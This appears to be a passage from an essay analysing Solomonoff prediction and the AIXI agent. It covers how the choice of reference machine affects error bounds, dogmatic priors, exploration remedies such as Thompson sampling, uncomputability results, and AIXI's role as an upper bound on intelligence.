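But the weights in that average come from a reference machine. Li and Teng also calculated a bound on the average excess error when one machine supplies the weights for training and another supplies them for the test. If the two machines' program lengths differ by at most c bits, the bound is of the order of c + 4ᶜη. For an exact mixture, η is zero and only the first term remains. For an approximation, a modest c of 10 multiplies η by about a million, and the hundred bits that Hutter considers reasonable multiply it by about 10⁶⁰. These are upper limits, and the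 error may be much smaller for particular pairs of machines. Still, in the convergence reply, the choice of machine adds a fixed amount of error that more data will eventually outweigh, and approximation can make that amount exponentially larger.

All of this supposes that η is finite, and over an unlimited horizon it never is for a predictor that can run. Suppose a computable predictor had a finite η. By Li and Teng's bound, its total squared error would be finite for every computable source. But its diagonal sequence is a computable source, and every round of it after the first adds at least (½)² + (½)² = ½ to the squared error. The total is therefore infinite, which is a contradiction. (If the construction has to use approximate comparisons with ½, each round still adds at least 0.32.)

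The bounds therefore apply to runnable predictors only up to some finite horizon, and η must grow without limit as that horizon gets longer. If the diagonal sequence has weight 2⁻²⁰, for example, the total error on it passes 11,520 after about 23,000 rounds, so η must exceed 0.01 by then. In the long run η must rise by at least about 0.46w bits per round, where w is the sequence's weight. This may be far too slow to notice for a large predictor, because the obvious program for the diagonal sequence contains the whole predictor. If no much shorter program exists, w is roughly 2^(−1,000,000) for a predictor a million bits long. The result rules out a permanent guarantee, but a computable predictor could still be a good approximation over any horizon that matters in practice.

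Li and Teng fix a horizon when they turn to predictors trained on a finite number of sequences. The expected divergence can still be infinite, because a trained predictor may give probability zero to something that happened to be missing from its training data. They therefore measure the departure from ξ in squared error, and the part due to limited data then shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. Using squared error doesn't help over an unlimited horizon, because a finite total departure would again imply a finite total error on every computable source.

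### Neural networks as approximations

The most developed attempts to approximate Solomonoff prediction use neural networks. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, trace the method to a 2024 paper by Grau-Moya and others. That team ran random programs of limited length and running time on a universal machine and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. The predictor with the lowest average log loss on such data is the mixture that generated them. As the limits rise, that mixture approaches a normalised Solomonoff prior.

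Most random programs print trivial strings, so Grau-Moya's team drew programs from a simple statistical model of program text, which produced 137 times as many non-trivial ones. They also proved that almost any computable way of sampling programs yields, in the limit, the Solomonoff prior of some reference machine, so choosing a sampler amounts to choosing a reference machine. The convergence reply would justify that choice if length and running time were unlimited. Under practical limits, the trained network is one more computable predictor, and the effect of the choice is not guaranteed to fade.

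Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proposes learning the reference machine from data, because Solomonoff prediction deals with one sequence at a time and has no counterpart to training on a dataset. The proposal puts a prior over all universal machines and updates it on the sequences in the dataset. But Young also proves that the priors obtained by averaging over machines are exactly the Solomonoff priors. Averaging therefore gives the prior of some single machine, which is also uncomputable, and it requires another choice, of how to weight the machines.

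Good predictions are weak evidence that a network approximates the Solomonoff prior. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that any sufficiently general predictor will exploit statistical regularities in the data. Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic about the comparison, but accept that a gap will remain because real networks have bounded memory and human data do not cover the output of every program.

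They also report an experiment on data from sources in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. An exact Bayesian predictor for these sources is known and can be run. They trained Transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design, on sequences of 256 symbols, and both nearly matched the exact predictor at that length. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the exact predictor still worked and the LSTMs got somewhat worse, but the Transformers failed completely.

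## Applying the test to AIXI and agents modelled on it

AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff prediction to the harder case of an agent whose actions, unlike a predictor's guesses, change the data. In each round the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far, including the agent's actions. A policy is a rule that picks an action after every possible history.

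AIXI has a learning part and a planning part. The learning part is a universal mixture, an average over environments instead of sources:

ξ = w₁ν₁ + w₂ν₂ + w₃ν₃ + …

The list includes every computable environment. As before, the weight of each is roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length of its shortest program on the reference machine. For the planning part, let V(π, ν) be the total reward that policy π can expect in environment ν, with later rewards discounted and the total rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI is the policy that maximises

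V(π, ξ) = w₁V(π, ν₁) + w₂V(π, ν₂) + w₃V(π, ν₃) + …

Much of the predictor's guarantee also holds for AIXI. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) gives a version of the error bound for agents, in which the total expected squared error of ξ's predictions is at most K ln 2 for any fixed sequence of actions. AIXI therefore learns to predict the results of its actions, but the bound doesn't cover the results of actions it never takes.

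### Why the choice of machine need not wash out

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.1 per round forever. The agent can permanently depart from it, and will then receive either 1 in every round or 0 in every round. The expected reward per round is 0.1 for staying and p for departing, where p is the probability the agent assigns to the good outcome. An agent with p = 0.05 never departs, while an agent with p = 0.5 departs at once. Staying gives the same reward whichever outcome departure would bring, so the first agent's p is still 0.05 after a million rounds.

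The two priors allow the same possibilities, and each gives every possibility at least a tenth of the probability the other does. On any shared record, their total log losses therefore differ by at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If both agents watched somebody else depart, they would agree from then on. But the cautious agent only sees the results of staying, so its behaviour never converges with the bold agent's. If departing would have been good, the cautious agent earns 0.1 forever instead of 1.

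It matters that departure is irrevocable. If the agent could return after one bad round, it would try departing even with p = 0.05, provided it valued each round at more than about 53% of the one before. Bayesian agents do explore when they expect to gain from it, and their prior determines whether they expect a gain.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of reference machine can put AIXI in the cautious agent's position. Take any computable policy π and a small number ε. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but pays 0 forever after the first departure from it. Then mix the two:

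ξ′ = ½·ν + (ε/2)·ξ

This is still a universal mixture, because every environment keeps a positive weight. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no evidence can shift their relative weights, which stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). For ε = 0.05, these are about 95.2% and 4.8%. Departing from π is worth at most 0.048, even if its expected reward under ξ is the maximum. AIXI will therefore follow π as long as π's expected value under ξ is above 0.05.

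For example, suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and π gets only every third bit right. An AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior earns an average of 1/3, less than it would by guessing at random. It follows π even when it foresees that the next guess will earn nothing. An AIXI that looks only one round ahead does succeed at such tasks, because it has nothing to lose by departing from π when π's guess looks sure to fail.

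A dogmatic machine need not be far from an ordinary one. With ε = 0.05, ξ′ gives every history at least 1/40 of the probability that ξ gives it, so its total log loss is at most 5.3 bits higher. Leike and Hutter also calculate the length of the translator that the original machine needs to run the dogmatic one. Apart from a constant, this is the combined length of the shortest programs for π, ε and the original machine. If π is as simple as "always do nothing", the total could well be under the hundred bits that Hutter considers reasonable. A translator that short would guarantee that two predictors have similar total losses, but two agents may still behave differently forever.

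Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. The convergence reply therefore fails for agents even with unlimited computation.

Their other example, the indifference prior, applies to an agent that cares only about its first m rounds. Each program on the new machine starts with m extra bits, which scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Every sequence of actions has the same expected outcome when averaged over all scramblings, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. The result also fails if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

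### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, even one that does nothing, has this property in the class of all computable environments. Suppose a rival does better than a policy π in one environment. The two policies must then choose different actions after some finite history. We can write a program for an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the same next action as π and 0 forever if it does not. The program only has to store that history and that action, so it exists even when π is uncomputable. π does better than the rival in this environment, so the rival does not do at least as well as π in every environment.

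Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence in 2007. A policy's Legg–Hutter intelligence, V(π, ξ) in the notation above, is its average value across all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition if the same reference machine defines both the agent and the measure.

If the machines differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter show this by choosing a computable policy with a very low score and giving AIXI a dogmatic prior that favours it. They can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure, putting nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to 1 forever. AIXI then scores almost 0, while other policies score almost 1. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is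 also a machine under which it scores within ε of the maximum. Leike and Hutter therefore regard AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the machine.

Hutter wrote in 2005 that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's doctoral thesis, concludes that no optimality result for AIXI is both nontrivial and independent of the prior. Later researchers on universal agents accept this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a conjecture that AIXI would almost surely come to act optimally in every computable environment, and reports that it is false because some universal priors prevent this.

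### Exploration as a remedy

The prior's bias persists because the agent explores too little, so one remedy is to make it explore more than it expects to be worthwhile. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues studied a method for this, proposed by William Thompson in 1933, in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016). The agent draws an environment at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment, and then draws again. It must follow each policy for long enough to include most of the discounted reward.

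They proved that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero in every environment on the list. The result holds for any prior that gives each environment a positive weight. Two such agents that start from different reference machines will therefore both approach the best value available to them, which restores something close to the convergence reply.

In the earlier example, the cautious agent has a 5% chance of drawing the good outcome each time, and it departs the first time it draws it. It has about a 92% chance of departing within 50 draws and is certain to depart eventually. By its own estimate, however, departing has a 95% chance of leaving it with nothing forever. Even then, the agent would count as asymptotically optimal, because no available action would earn more. Leike concludes more generally in his thesis that where mistakes can be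 permanent, an agent must either get caught in a trap or fail to be asymptotically optimal.

The guarantee is more useful when an agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if the expected value lost by switching to the best policy late, rather than following it from the start, shrinks over time. In such environments, with a suitable discount, the total reward that Thompson sampling loses grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round tends to zero. Leike and colleagues give no rate at which the agent approaches optimal value, and think concrete rates are probably impossible for such large classes of environments.

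Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp calculates how much information it expects to gain by exploring, and explores whenever that amount exceeds a threshold that falls towards zero over time. In the example, departure would yield about 0.29 bits on average, so BayesExp departs once the threshold is below that. It is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its average shortfall over all rounds so far tends to zero with probability one. Leike and Hutter doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good criterion, because BayesExp has to take actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

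### Agents that can run

Exploration reduces the dependence on the reference machine but does not make the agent computable. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is uncomputable for every reference machine. Suppose it were computable. Then a computable environment could simulate AIXI, give reward 0 as long as the agent acted as AIXI does, and give reward 1 forever after any other action. AIXI would learn that its own policy gets no reward there. But this environment has some positive weight w, so deviating from that policy would always have a value of at least w. AIXI would therefore eventually take an action that AIXI does not take, which is a contradiction.

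The construction resembles Putnam's diagonal sequence and works against any deterministic computable agent. It produces an environment where the agent receives reward 0 forever, although departing once from its policy would bring reward 1 forever. Randomising helps only a little. If the agent has two actions, an environment can calculate their probabilities to within 0.1 and give reward 1 only for the action with the lower estimate. The agent then receives less than 0.6 per round on average, although another policy would receive 1. Therefore no computable agent, including computable versions of Thompson sampling and BayesExp, can be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, even in the weak sense.

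There are also limits on approximating AIXI. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it, is not even limit computable in general. One difficulty is that two actions may have exactly the same value without any finite computation establishing the tie. Another is that the original definition counts only rewards in histories that continue forever, but some environments in the mixture may stop.

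Leike and Hutter removed both difficulties by counting every reward the agent receives and accepting any action within ε of the best. The resulting agent is limit computable, and ε can shrink over time. (*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to goals other than total reward, and finds that some of these computability results depend on the form of the goal.) Leike and Hutter also modified BayesExp in this way and obtained a limit-computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal.

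A limit-computable agent still has to act before it can confirm that its choice of action has stopped changing. As with predictors, any computable stopping rule makes the agent runnable, but it then fails in some computable environment. For some reference machines, even coming within 1/9 of the optimum would require solving the halting problem. In Leike and Hutter's construction, one action gives a reward of ½ forever, and the other gives a reward of 1 forever if a certain search ever succeeds. If the search never succeeds, the environment ends.

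Veness and colleagues built the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI by replacing both its planner and its learning method. Planning exactly would require examining every possible future. With two actions and four possible percepts per round, ten rounds have more than a billion possible futures. Their agent instead samples futures at random and spends more time on the promising ones. For learning, it uses context tree weighting, an efficient way to average over models in which the next symbol depends on a limited number of recent ones. This class is far narrower than the class of all computable environments.

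They reported encouraging results in several environments with chance events and hidden information. Their error bound applies to this agent too, but it now depends on how well the best model in the narrow class matches the environment, and it guarantees nothing if none of the models is good.

### AIXI as a design, a standard and an upper bound

Nobody can build AIXI itself, so as a design it matters only as a model for agents that can run. Those agents are computable, so under the second horn of Neth's dilemma they are not universal. Such an agent may still perform very well, but the evidence for that has to come from tests or from an analysis of its narrower model class, since it has no guarantee for all computable environments.

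AIXI can also serve as a standard for practical agents to approach. Veness and colleagues describe it as a notion of optimality that can guide the design of algorithms, and *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) calls practical approximations "a key area of interest". Leike and Hutter hold that any such ideal must at least be limit computable, a condition their ε-optimal version meets. The first horn applies here because someone has to decide which AIXI to approach. This choice would stop mattering for predictors if computation were unlimited, but it can matter forever for agents unless they add exploration and accept its risks.

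The third use is as a definition of machine intelligence, or an upper bound on it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Hutter and Legg, places AI systems on a continuum of Legg–Hutter intelligence. The continuum runs from human-level systems, through systems that outperform large groups of human experts, to universal AI, which the paper defines as AIXI. The paper also states that neither AIXI nor the intelligence measure is computable.

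Genewein and colleagues also write that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and are "guaranteed to improve with more compute and runtime". They think these algorithms suggest that intelligence is a continuous score that can, in principle, keep rising with more computation and data. But the algorithms are still impractical. Brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for only linear gains, and Genewein and colleagues say that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive.

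For a fixed reference machine, Leike and Hutter's results support the claim that AIXI can be approached from below. Discounting gives distant rewards almost no weight. If each round counts 1% less than the one before, everything after round 1,000 makes up about 0.004% of the total weight. A finite table of AIXI's early actions would therefore score almost as well as AIXI. Nobody can calculate which table that is, but an algorithm can try all finite tables in parallel and calculate a rising lower bound on each one's score. The best of these bounds approaches AIXI's score as the search continues, though nobody can tell how large the remaining gap is.

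This kind of progress is compatible with Neth's dilemma, because it concerns a single machine and a score that depends mostly on early rounds. The progress is also towards whichever policy scores highest under that machine. If the machine is dogmatic about doing nothing, more computation brings the search closer to the score of an agent that does nothing for as long as its prospects stay above ε. The possible scores can also have large gaps between them. Leike and Hutter describe a mixture that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment whose first action decides between a reward of 1 forever and 0 forever, so no policy, computable or not, can score between 0.001 and 0.999.

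Uncomputability alone does not invalidate an upper bound, because nobody has to run a bound. Engineers use the limits that thermodynamics sets on engines even though they cannot build an engine that reaches them, and Genewein and colleagues make a similar comparison. For any fixed reference machine, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under that machine's prior. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every individual environment. An agent with a much lower expected reward than AIXI may therefore still do better in the actual world.

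The choice of machine affects the bound more than uncomputability does, because it determines which agents count as close to the maximum. Genewein and colleagues write that people often consider this choice irrelevant in the limit, but concede that it may be a problem in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. That would favour the patterns in those sources, so someone would still have to justify choosing them.
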